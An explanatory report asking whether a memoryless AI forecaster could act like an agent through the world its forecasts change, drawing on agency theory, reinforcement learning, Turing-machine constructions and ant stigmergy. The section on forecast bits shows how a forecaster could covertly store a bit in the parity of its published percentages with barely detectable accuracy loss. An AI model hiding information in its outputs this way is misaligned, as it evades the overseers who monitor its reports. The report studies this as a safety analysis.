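# Can a stateless predictor become an agent through the world its outputs change?

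## What is a stateless predictor, and what would make it an agent?

A stateless predictor is a system that answers each question from that question alone, keeping no record of earlier questions or answers. Some AI designers consider this a safety feature, reasoning that a system with no memory between answers can hardly carry out a plan that takes many answers to complete. But people act on predictions, and their actions change the world, which supplies the next question and sometimes the data for training the next version of the predictor. The predictor's surroundings may therefore hold the record that it lacks. Whether a predictor in such a loop could come to behave like an agent, something that pursues goals, depends on two things that are easily confused: where information is stored and where a goal would come from.

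*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a predictor as a function that takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), the estimated probability, strictly between 0 and 1, that y is true given x. The definition comes from the Scientist AI, a design by the research organisation LawZero for a system that estimates probabilities and has no aims of its own. The predictor is stateless if its output depends only on the current query (x, y), so that Q has "no writable memory that persists across query evaluations". If it is asked the same question on Monday and on Friday, it returns the same number, apart from sampling noise, whatever anyone asked in between.

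Every morning, a forecaster of this kind might receive a query containing a bank's latest figures and publish the probability that the bank will fail. The bank's depositors would read the forecast, and some would withdraw their money.

### Four places where state can sit

State is whatever carries information from one moment to a later one. Some state exists only while the system works on a single query. Bengio and colleagues allow the system to reach an answer through a long internal process, in which one component proposes statements that might explain the case, Q rates each statement, and the system averages the results. This process can hold a lot of information, but the definition permits it because none of that information is kept after the query ends.

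A predictor can also keep state between queries, in a notebook or a running tally of past forecasts. Statelessness rules this out, but only for Q. The scaffold, the ordinary code that sends queries to Q and decides what to do with the answers, may keep a log. If the scaffold copies the log into the next query, Q receives a record of its own past as input and still satisfies the definition of stateless.

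The predictor's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it is in use. But developers may later retrain it on newer data, which contain traces of the effects of earlier forecasts. Bengio and colleagues keep these effects out of the current training run but allow them, as ordinary observations, into a larger dataset for a later run. Information about past forecasts can therefore pass from one version of the predictor to the next, even though each version is stateless.

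The remaining place is the world. The bank's reserves this morning depend on how many people withdrew money after reading yesterday's forecast.

### The loop

Two lines describe the arrangement:

output = Q(input)

next input = g(world, output)

Here g stands for everything that happens between one forecast and the next query: people read the number, money moves, and the bank's accountants draw up new figures. "World" means whatever persists through these events, such as the bank's reserves.

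An invented example shows how the pair of lines makes forecasts depend on earlier forecasts. Suppose the bank begins with reserves of 100 million. Q returns 5%, plus one percentage point for every million missing from that 100, and depositors withdraw each day a share of the reserves equal to the forecast. On Monday the forecast is 5% and reserves fall to 95 million. Tuesday's forecast is 10%, reserves fall to 85.5 million, and Wednesday's forecast is 19.5%. If a printing error had put Monday's forecast at 0%, nobody would have withdrawn anything, and Tuesday's forecast would have been 5%. Q is the same function in both cases and uses only the day's reserves, but Tuesday's forecast still depends on Monday's because Tuesday's output is Q(g(world, Monday's output)).

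This requires that the world respond to the output and that the next query contain something the response changed. If depositors ignored the forecast, or if the next query left out the reserves, the forecast would not affect the next one.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling deliberately built such an arrangement in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. In one of their problems, a cart must drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back, but between the two it cannot sense whether it is loaded. A fixed rule that maps the current observation to the next move fails, because the same observation requires moving right on the way out and left on the way back. One bit stored outside the rule solves this. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and clears it at the loading point, and it moves right while the bit is set and left while it is clear. The rule is still memoryless, but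 together with the bit it behaves as if it remembered. The bit supplies only memory, while the cart's goal came from the reward the researchers used to train it.

A trace can serve as memory without anyone intending it to. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that a different observation came earlier. Their example is a folded page corner, from which a reader can tell that she had the page open and unfolded before. They proved that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation and still carry the same information about what comes next. They also trained simple learning programs to find a goal on a simulated grid. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible shortest path collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. This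 shows that a trace can substitute for internal capacity, but because the experimenters drew the path, it doesn't show how often a learner will leave useful traces of its own. The bank's low reserves are a weaker trace than an artifact because they make it likely, but not certain, that there was an alarming forecast earlier in the week.

Versions of g also appear in research on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the outcomes they forecast. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), Brown, Hod and Kalemaj made a population's response depend on both the deployed model and the population's current state. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) expresses this as a transition map, which takes the previous data distribution and the deployed model and gives the next distribution. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026),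 the data may depend in any way on every model deployed so far. For example, listeners' behaviour on a music platform may depend on its whole history of recommendations. In this literature "stateless" describes a world that reacts only to the current model, whereas in the bank example the predictor is stateless and the world has state.

### From drift to planning

The loop provides memory. We need to name four kinds of behaviour before we can settle whether it also provides anything like a goal.

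Drift is the least agent-like case. A repeated process settles into some condition, called an attractor, whether or not anything aims at it. With the invented numbers above, the bank loses nearly all its reserves within a week, even though the rule inside Q refers only to the size of the reserves.

In feedback, a variable stays near some level because departures from it trigger corrections. Suppose the central bank lends to the troubled bank whenever the forecast passes 20%. When reserves fall, the forecast rises, the central bank makes a loan, and reserves recover. The forecast works like the thermometer in a thermostat. Any goal here belongs to the officials who chose the 20% threshold.

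Selection can also favor a predictor for the effects of its outputs. If a newspaper tries out ten forecasters and keeps the one whose forecasts were followed by the fewest bank failures, it may well keep one that understates the risk of failure. The newspaper prints that forecaster because of how its forecasts affected depositors, even if no part of its computation refers to depositors.

A planning forecaster predicts what depositors would do in response to each number it could publish, then publishes the number whose outcome ranks highest by some standard. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines functional agency in roughly these terms, requiring a system to generate actions toward an objective and to have a model of how actions relate to outcomes. Planning is the straightforward case of steering, which means choosing outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. In selection,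 the choosing happened earlier, when the newspaper picked its forecaster. Having a model of the depositors is not enough to count as planning, since a forecaster may need one just to be accurate. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to forecast the effects of its own published answers without choosing answers for those effects.

### Three accounts of agency

One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent, which means working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation and expecting it to act accordingly. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) calls the third method the intentional stance, and holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted this way reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs. One could object that even a lectern then qualifies, since it can be said to want to stay where it is. Dennett replied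 that this gives nobody any power to predict lecterns that they lacked before. In his view, an observer is free to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. For the bank forecaster, we can already predict every number from the rule about reserves, so talk of what the forecaster wants does not improve the prediction. An observer who could see only the rising forecasts and the shrinking bank might still find such talk useful, which is a reason to look for a test that examines what produces the pattern.

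In LawZero's own account, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base agency on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others) and intelligence, each a matter of degree. They count memory as part of intelligence, so removing the forecaster's memory between queries would lower its intelligence somewhat but would not change its goal-directedness. They regard a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. In their view, a classifier trained with the standard logarithmic score has no preference, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class does. By that standard, a forecaster whose trainers gave failures double weight would have a preference of sorts, even if no depositor ever read its forecasts. The account helps in judging how risky a design is, but it is less useful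 for deciding whether particular forecasts depend on their effects.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing if its actions had different effects. The paper begins with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as a purpose-built plug would, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices for profit does meet the definition, since it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

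The worked example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter lowers that probability to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change over repeated trials, it goes left. As a further check, the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. The mouse should then stop responding to changes in the cheese's probable location. If it still responds, the response had some other cause.

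### The working test, and what it leaves out

This report uses the causal account as its working test from here on, because it concerns why the outputs are what they are and can, at least in principle, be run as an experiment. If depositors reversed their habits, so that an alarming forecast brought money in, the test would be whether the rule behind the forecasts, or behind the loans, changed. Kenton and colleagues find that the answer often depends on whether one includes the process that created the system. A thermostat does not adapt if someone swaps its heater for a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. Likewise, a policy learned by reinforcement learning (training by reward) is generally not an agent once its weights are frozen, but the training process and the policy together are an agent.

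| Behaviour | Does the system in use adapt? | Does it adapt if one includes the process that made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | No, if nobody chose the rule for its effects |
| Feedback | No | Yes: officials would write another lending rule |
| Selection | No | Yes: the newspaper would keep another forecaster |
| Planning | Yes, given information about the change | Yes |

A stateless planner can still pass the test. If each morning's query includes a report on how depositors have recently reacted, a forecaster with no memory can adjust its prediction in response.

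The test can also detect influence that runs through training data. An earlier proposal was to reward recommender systems for the clicks a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks, so that they would have no incentive to shift users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit such a model to past clicks. The system would then still adapt to its own influence on people, because if recommendations swayed people differently, the predicted clicks would change, which would change the recommender's policy.

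The test's result depends on which variables the investigator includes. Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a learning system in which one component acts and another, the critic, predicts the reward and is penalised for squared error. The method classifies the critic as an agent whose goal is its own accuracy. By the same reasoning, almost any predictor, taken together with its training, is an agent with respect to its score, so that result is not very informative. In the bank example, the more useful test is whether the forecaster is an agent with respect to what happens to the deposits. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, so far without a formal proof, that every attribution of agency presupposes a boundary around the system, a choice of causal variables, a standard for what counts as a goal and a standard for what counts as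 adapting. The boundary is the most contestable of these in the bank example, since one could draw it around the forecaster alone or around the forecaster and its readers.

The formal method also overlooks influence by reputation, which is a serious gap for a forecaster that publishes daily to the same readers. Depositors may react both to today's number and to what they know of the forecaster's general rule, for instance that it always exaggerates. Kenton and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which one party's rule affects its own payoff only because another party adapts to the rule. Their algorithm wrongly classes the first party's decision as chance.

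The test gives a yes or no answer, but two forecasters may differ only in degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a graded measure, which is zero for any variable the system cannot influence, though its experiments so far are small. Neither the test nor the measure assesses damage, since the drifting forecaster fails the test even though its forecasts lead depositors to empty the bank.

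## Does pursuing a goal require memory?

Many systems hold something near a target without remembering anything. The heating in a house does this, and so would a central bank that lends whenever a forecast passes 20%. How much such a system can achieve depends on how much it can detect when it acts, and on whether it can leave something in its surroundings that it will detect later.

### Control without memory

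A proportional controller responds in proportion to the gap between a target and the current reading. Suppose a heater has a target of 20°C and each minute adds 0.4 degrees of warmth for every degree the room is below the target. The air outside is at 10°C, and each minute the room loses a tenth of its difference from the outside. If the room starts at 14°C, the heater adds 2.4 degrees in the first minute and the room loses 0.4, which brings it to 16°C. The next three minutes bring it to 17, 17.5 and 17.75. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 12°C, the same rule brings it to 15, 16.5 and 17.25. The controller needs no record of the window, because it can calculate the gap from the current temperature and the target.

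The room settles at 18 degrees instead of the target of 20 because at 20 the heater would be off and the room would cool. Engineers usually remove this offset by adding up past errors and heating in proportion to the total, which takes memory. But the total can be stored outside the controller. For example, a rule could open a valve slightly further for each degree below 20 and close it slightly for each degree above, with the valve staying in position between adjustments. The valve would stop moving only when the room is at 20. Its position would be a running total of past errors, so the rule would need only the current temperature.

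Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain outputs that would overshoot it. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in their sense, but a clock is not, because its movement does not work toward any final condition. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

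A standard objection is that the definition is too broad. A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, and for small pushes its equation is much like the heater's. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the ball because it has no energy source of its own, but a battery hardly seems to be the difference between a purpose and a physical tendency. They also conceded that the words "may be interpreted" in the definition are vague. The definition also leaves out some purposeful behavior, such as searching a drawer for matches that aren't there, since absent matches send no signals. This suggests that some purposes require an internal representation of the goal, which a thermostat lacks. So the 1943 account establishes that a memoryless device can correct errors, but it's much less convincing about what it means to have a goal.

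Feedback also works less well when the target moves. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast an amoeba, which follows a source wherever it is, with a cat, which runs toward where the mouse is going. A single glance gives the mouse's position but not its speed, so the cat needs either a direct sense of motion or a record of an earlier glance. The same problem comes up in balancing a pole. Choe (2019), in *Meaning vs. Information, Prediction vs. Memory, and Question vs. Answer*, reports that a feedforward neural network, in which signals run only from input to output, could balance a pole without velocity readings once it also received delayed copies of its inputs.

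### When the present shows everything

An exact result about when memory is unnecessary applies to finite, discounted Markov decision processes. Such a process has finitely many states s and actions a. Taking action a in state s brings a reward r(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k and the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. The process is fully observed if the decision-maker sees s before each choice. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in general it may use the whole history.

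The lecture notes *MDP Basics* state the theorem as "there always exists an optimal policy that is deterministic and Markovian". Such a policy assigns a fixed action to each state and ignores what led to that state. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, defines an optimal policy as one that does at least as well from every state as any other policy, including policies that use the entire history. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, give a computer-checked proof of the theorem.

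The reason is that r and P depend only on the present state and action. Two decision-makers who arrive at s by different routes have exactly the same prospects from then on, so there is a single best attainable total, V(s), and it satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Since there are finitely many actions, at least one of them reaches this maximum. The optimal policy takes such an action whenever s comes up. Discounting ensures that these single steps add up to V(s): after n steps, whatever the policy might still fall short by counts only γ^n times as much, and this shrinks to nothing as n grows.

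In chess, the state is the position of the pieces plus a few facts that a picture of the board leaves out, such as whether the king has moved, which affects castling, and whether positions have recurred, which affects draws. A player who takes over a game halfway needs this state but not the list of moves. Even a player who remembers nothing of the game, if given the state at each turn, can give up a piece on move 10 for an attack that succeeds on move 30, because the player can work out from each position what to do next.

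A system with no memory between answers can therefore carry out a plan that takes many answers, if each query shows enough of the situation and something makes its answers serve the plan. The theorem doesn't supply the second condition, since it takes the reward as given.

### What hidden information costs

In a partially observed process, several states can produce the same observation, so the guarantee fails. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan use an example with two states and two actions to show how badly it fails. The states are like two rooms that look alike, each with the same two buttons. In each room, one button gives a reward of R and sends the player to the other room, while the other button gives −R and leaves the player in place. The buttons swap roles between the rooms.

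A player who can tell the rooms apart earns R at every step. A memoryless player who can't tell them apart and always presses the same button earns R at most once, then loses R at every step after that. A player who tosses a coin at each step averages zero. Alternating the buttons does nearly as well as seeing the room, because the player makes at most one mistake. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are as follows.

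| Policy | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Sees which room it is in | 10 |
| Alternates the buttons | 8 at worst |
| Tosses a coin | 0 on average |
| Always presses the same button | −8 at best |

All of these gaps grow without limit as R increases. Randomness therefore helps a memoryless player, but a single bit of memory helps much more because it lets the player alternate. The bit can also come from outside the player. If each query included the date, a stateless system could press one button on even days and the other on odd days.

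Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Kaelbling (1996) adds that even the best one may perform very poorly. In her example, every fixed memoryless rule takes a robot infinitely many steps on average to reach a printer. Random moves would at least keep the robot from getting stuck in the hall, according to *State-Free Stochastic Policies*, but finding the best random policy is NP-hard too.

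These results concern the worst case. One of Littman's test problems is a grid with 46 states, 30 distinct observations and four possible moves, which allows 4^30 fixed policies, about a billion billion. *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* reports that simple learning methods still found the best one by spreading credit for each result over the last few steps.

### A lamp at the start of a corridor

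Suppose a lamp at the entrance of a corridor shows red or green with equal probability. Red means the reward is to the left at the far end, and green means it is to the right. The junction there looks the same in both cases.

A memoryless walker must therefore behave the same way at the junction whatever the lamp showed. If it turns left with probability p, it succeeds with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for every p, so randomising does not help here.

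Now let the walker drop a marker at the entrance, and suppose that the marker is visible from the junction. Four rules are enough:

- At a red lamp, drop the marker and walk on.
- At a green lamp, walk on.
- In the corridor, keep walking.
- At the junction, turn left if a marker is in view and right if not.

Each rule refers only to what the walker can see at that moment, and the walker always succeeds. If a cleaner removes markers with probability q, the success rate falls to 1 − q/2, because the walker fails only when the lamp was red and the marker is gone.

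In a wide enough corridor it wouldn't even need the marker. It could step to the left side at a red lamp and to the right side at a green one, stay on that side, and turn the same way at the end, so its position would record which lamp it had seen. A designer who wants to take away a system's external memory therefore has to consider everything the system can affect and later observe, which may include much more than the things that look like notes.

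Researchers call this problem the T-maze and use it to study internal memory. AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that a learner that remembers only its latest observations must keep at least as many as the corridor is long, and that the number of samples needed for learning generally grows exponentially with the number of observations kept. If the learner instead keeps a running average in which old observations fade slowly, the growth is polynomial. A marker that stays in view needs one bit, however long the corridor is.

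### Learning to leave a marker and use it

A designer wrote the walker's four rules. Experiments on whether a learning system would find such rules by itself have had mixed results.

The cart that Peshkin and colleagues trained had to learn when to set and clear its external bit. On a track with five locations, most of the 50 training runs settled on the shortest possible trip of nine steps, though a few reached it and then drifted away. The researchers then added a second loading point, where picking up a load brought a penalty. SARSA, a learning method that assigned equal blame to every action in a bad trip, no longer reliably reached a good policy. Another method, VAPS, which adjusts unlikely actions more than routine ones after an unexpected result, consistently came close to the best policy.

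This success didn't extend to every larger problem. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) tested VAPS with three external bits on a maze with 65 states and only 8 distinct observations, and VAPS failed to learn a good policy. Even when the memory is large enough for a task, the learner must still find a way to use it, and that search gets harder as the number of possible codes grows.

Martin and colleagues removed the special memory actions. In one of their experiments, the learner's movement left a visible trail on the grid, which slowly faded. The learner was rewarded only for reaching the goal. A learner with 256 weights per action did at least as well with the trail as a learner with more weights did without it. This setup is closer to a forecaster whose readers leave traces that nobody planned. But the simulation laid the trail automatically, so the learner only had to use it. The evidence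 was also weaker at 400 weights per action, where the difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance.

Evolution-like selection can produce agents that leave markers and read them. Choe describes three ways to make a neural network respond to the past: delayed inputs, recurrent connections that feed its activity back into it, and markers that it drops and later detects. Mahato, Kaliyur and colleagues later compared the three in *Use of External Markers by Reactive Agents as an Easier Evolutionary Route*. In their task, two balls fall at different speeds, one on the left and one on the right, and a simulated agent at the bottom has to catch both. By the time it has caught the fast ball, the slow one is outside the range of its sensors, so an agent that only reacts to what it senses stays where it is and misses the slow ball.

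An algorithm bred 200 networks at a time for up to 100 generations, scoring them mainly by how many balls they caught. A run succeeded if it produced a network that caught both balls whichever side the faster ball was on. The researchers ran the algorithm 150 times for each design.

| Kind of memory | Successful runs | Average generation of first success |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped markers | 100% | 11 |
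| Delayed inputs (four versions) | 61–77% | 47–53 |
| Recurrent connections | 36% | 59 |

The networks with markers had no internal memory, and they used the markers in several ways. Some left a long trail after catching the slow ball in one condition, and others began dropping markers immediately in the other. In preliminary runs that allowed both markers and recurrent connections, the selected networks relied heavily on the markers and had at most one recurrent loop.

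The size of the advantage is partly due to the researchers giving the marker networks a ready-made output for dropping markers and two sensors for detecting them, whereas the recurrent networks had to grow their loops by chance. Mahato and colleagues also expect markers to suit spatial tasks better than tasks such as remembering a sequence, and they note that markers from several agents could get mixed up. Ants, however, manage with shared scent trails. Like the cart's bit, the markers supplied only memory. The networks chased balls because selection favored networks that caught them.

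### A finite control with a tape

In principle, external memory can do much more than hold one bit. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a finite control and an unlimited tape. The control is a table. For each pair of a current state q and a symbol σ under the reading head, the table lists a symbol to write, a direction in which to move one square, and a next state:

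f(q, σ) = (σ′, left or right, q′)

The table never changes and may be tiny, but with the right one and enough tape, the machine can carry out any computation a computer can.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, built such a machine around the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B. With bounded input and no randomness, the model alone is equivalent to a finite automaton, a device with a limited number of configurations. Schuurmans connected it to a store of named values and used it to imitate a known universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. On each cycle, simple code fetches a prompt from the store and inserts the symbol under the head. The model returns the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt, and the code saves all three in the store. Each call to the model is stateless because the machine's current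 state is kept outside the model, as the name of the next prompt.

Schuurmans proved that the imitation is exact by checking all 29 prompts the model could receive. There are 29 rather than 30 because one of the 15 states ignores the symbol it reads. The model answered every prompt correctly, but Schuurmans describes its behaviour as brittle and could not get it to handle "if–then–else" instructions reliably.

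The model contributes little here, since a printed list of 29 answers would work equally well. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that relying on outside code to manage the memory weakens the result, and that a language model can be universal without such code, by generating text in the ordinary way from what it has already written. In both constructions, the unlimited computational power comes from repeatedly writing something down and reading it back. Language models that keep notes in files work similarly, though less exactly.

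Universality means that a stateless component could take part in any computation, but it doesn't make any particular computation likely. The same machine will sort a list or plan a robbery, depending on what is written on the tape. If the tape holds a planning program, the system may well pursue a goal, but that goal will come from whoever or whatever wrote the program. A published forecast also works poorly as a tape, because people and events alter what it leaves behind.

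### How many bits can a forecast carry?

Forecasts rounded to whole percentages hold little information. Each can take 99 values, from 1 to 99, so it carries at most log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. At one forecast a day, that comes to around 300 bytes a year. More decimal places raise the limit. In theory, a single number can hold an entire history. AIhub gives the example of a running average that forgets quickly but still preserves every past observation in its finer digits. Rounding the published numbers removes those digits.

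A forecaster that has to stay accurate can't use all 6.6 bits freely, but it could use a few of them with little loss of accuracy. Suppose it stores one bit by publishing an even percentage for "red" and an odd one for "green", shifting its best forecast by one percentage point when necessary. Under squared-error scoring, a forecast that is off by d adds d² to the expected loss, so a one-point shift adds 0.0001. If half the forecasts need shifting, the average increase is 0.00005. For an event with a true probability of 5%, even a perfect forecaster has an expected loss of 0.0475, so the code would raise the loss by only about 0.1%, which would be hard to notice.

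If each day's query quotes the previous day's forecast, the forecaster gets the bit back intact and can copy it into each new forecast until the day the bit matters. The published number plays the same role as the marker in the corridor.

The bit takes much longer to get through if it has to return through depositors' behaviour. Suppose the share they withdraw still follows the forecast, but with random variation that has a standard deviation of five percentage points. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance), then limits a one-point shift to ½ log₂(1 + 1/25), or just under 0.03 bits a day. Getting one reliable bit through would take about five weeks. A forecaster that covered a thousand similar banks could send the same bit through all of them at once, which would take less than a day if their depositors varied independently.

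A forecast's limited capacity to carry information is therefore a weak safeguard. The cart, the walker and the player in the two rooms each needed only one bit, and even a forecast rounded to the nearest ten points can carry more than three. The need to acquire a code is a more serious obstacle, because writing and reading it are useless without each other. Training that scores each prediction separately gives no incentive to start writing a code, since doing so makes today's forecast less accurate and any benefit goes to a later one.

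## What do social insects show about coordination through the environment?

Ants and termites already have both halves of such a code, since they leave traces in their surroundings and respond to the traces they find. This lets a colony find a short route to food or build a nest that no single worker could survey. Colonies are probably the best-studied natural case of memory outside the individual, and biologists also have a good account of where their apparent purpose comes from.

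### Grassé's termites

Each insect in a colony seems to work alone, yet the colony's work looks organised. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* describes two early responses to this paradox. Some scientists treated the colony as an organism with laws of its own. The French biologist Étienne Rabaud held instead that collective work was just many individual jobs done side by side.

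In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed that termites coordinate through the half-built nest. Workers begin by dropping pellets of earth at random. Once the pellets in one spot are dense enough, they prompt passing termites to add more, and pillars and then arches grow there. Grassé called this stigmergy, from the Greek for "sting" and "work". Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella quote his definition in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*: "stimulation of the workers by the very performances they have achieved". The word now covers any coordination in which the traces of earlier actions prompt later ones, without direct communication.

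The same mechanism can organise the work of a single animal. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a solitary wasp, *Paralastor*, that lines a hole with mud and builds a curved mud funnel over the entrance in five stages. Each completed stage is the cue for the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The wasp inspected the damage several times, then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first, because a hole in mud is its normal cue to start a funnel. It evidently judged its progress more from the funnel itself than from any memory of building it.

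### How an ant trail forms

As Argentine ants walk, they deposit a pheromone, a chemical their nestmates can smell, which slowly evaporates. An ant that reaches a fork tends to take the more strongly marked branch and adds its own pheromone there, increasing the difference between the branches for the next ant. Each ant's input is the smell at the fork and its output is a turn, while the pheromone on the ground records earlier turns.

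Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, filmed ants exploring an empty arena and analysed about 600,000 observations of their movements. They estimated the pheromone at each point from the number of ants that had passed. Ants turned toward the side with more of it, by an angle proportional to

(L − R) / (L + R)

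where L and R are the amounts ahead on the left and on the right. Only the pheromone within about a centimetre in front of the ant mattered, and the ants did not add up what they had smelled over time. In this one respect, an Argentine ant on a trail is close to a stateless rule.

### The double bridge

In 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues published an experiment in which a bridge with two branches of equal length connected a nest of Argentine ants to food. At first the ants used both branches about equally. Then one branch happened to get a few more ants, its pheromone trail grew stronger, and nearly all the traffic moved onto it. *Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006) reports that the ants settled on each branch in about half of the repetitions, as expected if the outcome was due to chance.

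The following rule fits the results:

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

P(A) is the probability that the next ant takes branch A, and A and B on the right side of the equation are the numbers of ants that have used each branch so far. The constant k sets how many crossings it takes before the trail has much influence, and n sets how sharply ants favour the stronger trail. Simulations matched the real ants when k was about 20 and n about 2. The rule leaves out evaporation because a trial lasted only about an hour.

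| Earlier crossings on A and B | A's share so far | Chance that the next ant takes A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | – | 50% |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 54% |
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 64% |
| 160 and 40 | 80% | 90% |

If A has had 60% of the crossings, its chance of getting the next ant is only 54% after ten crossings, so its share will tend to fall back. After a hundred crossings the chance is 64%, so its share will tend to grow. More generally, if A has had N/2 + d of the N crossings, with d small, its share is ½ + d/N and its chance of getting the next ant is about ½ + nd/(N + 2k). The chance exceeds the share once N exceeds 2k/(n − 1), which is 40 crossings with the fitted values. If n were 1, the chance would never exceed the share, and traffic would remain divided between the branches.

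The formula describes how the colony behaves, not a rule that each ant follows. Researchers fitted it to the traffic on the bridge, and the best-fitting value of n varies between set-ups. Perna and colleagues cite a corridor experiment that gave 4. The individual ants they tracked responded in simple proportion, which by itself resembles n = 1. But when Perna's team added random scatter to each ant's walking direction, the proportional response produced a steep curve like the colony's, so a colony can be decisive even if none of its ants are.

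Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, studied colonies given two branches of different lengths. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000), in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour*, summarise the results of 14 trials in which one branch was twice as long as the other and both were open from the start. Most colonies chose the shorter branch.

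No ant has to compare the branches for this to happen. Suppose 20 ants set out together, ten on each branch, and the short branch takes one minute and the long branch two. After a minute, ten ants reach the food by the short branch and turn back. At the food end, the short branch now has the marks of ten ants and the long one has none, because the ants on it are only halfway along. The chance of returning by the short branch is 30² / (30² + 20²), or 69%. When the ants on the long branch reach the food, the short branch already has more marks.

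### When the better branch comes late

In 18 further trials, the researchers opened the short branch 30 minutes after the long one. The colonies went on using the long branch.

Under the choice rule, if 100 ants have crossed by the long branch and none by the short, the next ant takes the short one with probability 20² / (20² + 120²), or 2.7%. The few ants that take it finish sooner, but they mark it far too rarely for its trail to catch up with the established one.

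Bonabeau and colleagues point out that faster evaporation could free the colony from an established trail, but that the Argentine ant's trail lasts too long for this to happen. Computer scientists who used the same mechanism to solve routing problems had to raise the evaporation rate well above biologically plausible levels.

Faster evaporation helps a colony leave a bad route, but it can also prevent the colony from settling on one of two equal routes, as an invented extension of the rule shows. Suppose ten ants cross each minute, each leaving one mark. If half of the trail evaporates each minute, the total levels off at 20 marks. When these are all on the long branch, a newly opened short branch attracts 20% of the ants, which gives it a reasonable chance of taking over. But 20 is below the threshold of 40 from the earlier calculation, so this colony could never settle on one of two equal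 branches. If only a tenth evaporates each minute, the total levels off at 100. The colony can then settle, with about 96 marks on one branch and 4 on the other, but a newly opened short branch again attracts less than 3% of the ants, so the colony stays on the long one.

### What counts as a trace

Grassé's account doesn't specify what a builder responds to. Khuong, Gautrais and colleagues (2016) studied this in the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, in *Stigmergic construction and topochemical information shape ant nest architecture*. They measured how ants pick up and drop pellets, then used the measurements in a three-dimensional simulation. Building in the simulation depends mainly on two things: pheromone that ants add to the pellets, which makes further deposits at the same place more likely, and the ants' body size, which they use to judge the height at which a pillar should spread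 into a roof. The simulated ants, like real ones, built regularly spaced pillars with caps that widened and merged.

The pheromone's lifetime strongly affected the nest's shape. *Modern termites inherited the potential of collective construction from their common ancestor* notes that the same model can reproduce the nests of three *Lasius* species with changes only to the evaporation rate. This supports the model, though less directly than identifying the pheromone would. The team had not yet identified it when National Geographic's *Ants write architectural plans into the walls of their buildings* reported the work.

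In termites, the case for a building pheromone is weaker. In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024) gave small groups of *Coptotermes gestroi* a damp clay disc covered with pellets that carried no pheromone. In most trials the disc also had two small pillars or a low wall. The termites collected pellets from all over the disc but dropped them mainly at the tips of the pillars and along the disc's edge. The pillar tips were both the highest and the most sharply curved places. The wall helped separate the effects of height and curvature because its top was equally high all along but curved most at the ends, and in 7 of 11 trials the deposits concentrated at those ends.

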